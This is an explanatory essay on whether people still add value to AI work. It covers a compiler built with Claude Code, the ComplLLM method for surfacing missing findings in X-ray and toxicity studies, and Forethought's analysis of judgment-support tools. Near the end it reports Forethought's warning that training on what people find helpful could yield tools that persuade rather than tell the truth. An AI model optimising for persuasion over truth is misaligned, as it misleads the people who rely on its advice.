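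People still added a lot to AI's work on software in early 2026. Paul Biggar, who has a doctorate in compiler design, built a compiler with Claude Code in one to two weeks, a job he estimated would otherwise have taken at least two years. *Cyborg evals* compares the cost of this project with that of a compiler Anthropic's agents built mostly unattended, and reports a benefit from combining human and AI work. The two compilers were different, so the comparison is loose, and agents have improved considerably since. The essay proposes repeating the comparison for each new model, working alone and with a person. Once the model alone can do everything the pair can, the person no longer adds anything on those tasks.

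Such tests are easier to run than tests of how much people gain from AI, because unaided workers are becoming hard to find. When METR surveyed software developers, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks from its study because they did not want to do them without AI. Measurements of f(0, L) will increasingly come from people who are out of practice at working without AI.

### Training a model to supply what is missing

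ComplLLM, a method from Guo, Hartline and colleagues, trains a language model to find information that an existing recommendation is missing. In the medical version, a vision model estimates the probability of heart dysfunction from a chest X-ray. The language model then reads the radiologist's written report and picks out findings that could improve that estimate.

To score those findings, the researchers have a language model list the findings in the reports and mark which reports contain each one. A regression then estimates the probability of heart dysfunction from the vision model's figure and any set of findings. The reward is how much better the best possible decision becomes when someone has the findings as well as the vision model's figure.

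Suppose only right decisions count and the vision model gives a 40% probability of heart dysfunction, so the best guess is that the heart is healthy. The report mentions fluid around the lungs, which raises the probability to 65% and reverses the guess. If the patient does have heart dysfunction, that finding earns the full reward. A finding that raised the probability only to 45% would earn nothing, because the guess would stay the same. When the report has nothing useful to add, the model earns the full reward for listing nothing. It gets no credit for findings the report doesn't contain.

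This reward needs no simulated user. It assumes a reader who combines the evidence perfectly, so it measures what the findings could add, regardless of how people actually use them. On the X-rays, the findings raised the best attainable accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9%. A cardiologist who looked at several of the cases mostly agreed with the findings, but in one case noticed that the model had missed the patient's history of heart problems.

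Guo and colleagues also tested the method on 232 people, who judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Everyone saw a label from one demographic group of annotators, and the majority verdict of all annotators counted as correct. With the label alone, participants were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw a second model's direct verdict, they were right 48.2% of the time, although in theory this was the most informative help offered. ComplLLM's short explanations, such as that the reply promoted violence, raised accuracy to 60.9%.

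The result supports judgment-support tools wherever a person has to make the decision, because a more accurate verdict does no good if people ignore it. However, it doesn't show that a person and a tool together outperform each one alone. Across the dataset, the group's label matched the majority 84.7% of the time. If the study's conversations were typical, participants could have gained more than 20 points by copying the label they were shown. Some of their "errors" may also have been honest disagreement about what is toxic, which scoring against the majority counts the same as bad judgment.

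The method also helps when no person makes the decision. Guo and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its human reviews, and had it predict whether a conference would accept the paper. It was right 76.6% of the time, and 78.9% when it also received ComplLLM's summary of what mattered in those reviews. A tool built to complement a person's decision can therefore also be used to automate decisions.

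On both the X-rays and the toxic replies, a single model that read the text and the recommendation together predicted the answer about as well as ComplLLM's findings did. The radiologist's report supplied information that the vision model lacked, but a machine could use it too once someone typed it in, so people who hold information are hard to replace only while they alone have it.

### What stays hard when tools are cheap to build

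Good judgment-support tools may be rare more because too little effort has gone into building them than because training methods are lacking. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an analysis of tools that help people work out what is true, argues that the main limit two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. Several very useful tools could now be built on existing models, it argues, but nobody has invested enough in building them.

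Forethought expects this limit to fade too. As AI systems take over product design, engineering and experiments, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power should be able to build strong judgment-support tools quickly. No experiment backs this forecast, but it fits the rapid progress of coding agents. If it is right, autonomy could help judgment support, because autonomous agents would do most of the building.

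Forethought expects adoption, trust and checking against the truth to stay hard. If engineering a tool costs £450,000 and testing it on people costs £50,000, testing is a tenth of the budget. If automation cuts the engineering cost to £50,000, testing becomes half the budget even though its price hasn't changed. As that share grows, developers have more incentive to skip testing on people.

Forecasting is one of the easier cases, because people eventually learn which forecasts were right and a tool can build a public record. But the same outcomes can be used to train a system that forecasts alone. Conceptual research is at the other extreme, because people often can't tell whether an explanation has clarified a problem or merely satisfied them. Forethought warns that rewarding what people find helpful in such research could produce persuasive tools instead of truthful ones, and a simulator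 that accurately copied people's reactions would have the same effect. So advice is easiest to train in fields where a machine can most easily take over the decision, and hardest where people have the best reasons to keep making it themselves. Medicine is in between, since many diagnoses have a right answer but the choice of treatment also depends on what the patient wants.

Users may come to trust a mediocre tool that arrives early and keep using it after better ones appear. The companies with enough computing power to build the best tools may also have commercial reasons to shape them. For example, a company that charges for each finished task has little reason to spend its budget making a person's share of the work more valuable.

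Forethought proposes collecting examples of good human judgment now, since more AI labour later won't necessarily speed this up. It also suggests that organisations with better incentives but less money could test other people's tools and publish the results, which could cost less than building their own. If those tests compared the AI system alone, the person alone and the two together, a hospital could see whether its doctors were improving the diagnoses before it decided to let the AI system diagnose alone.
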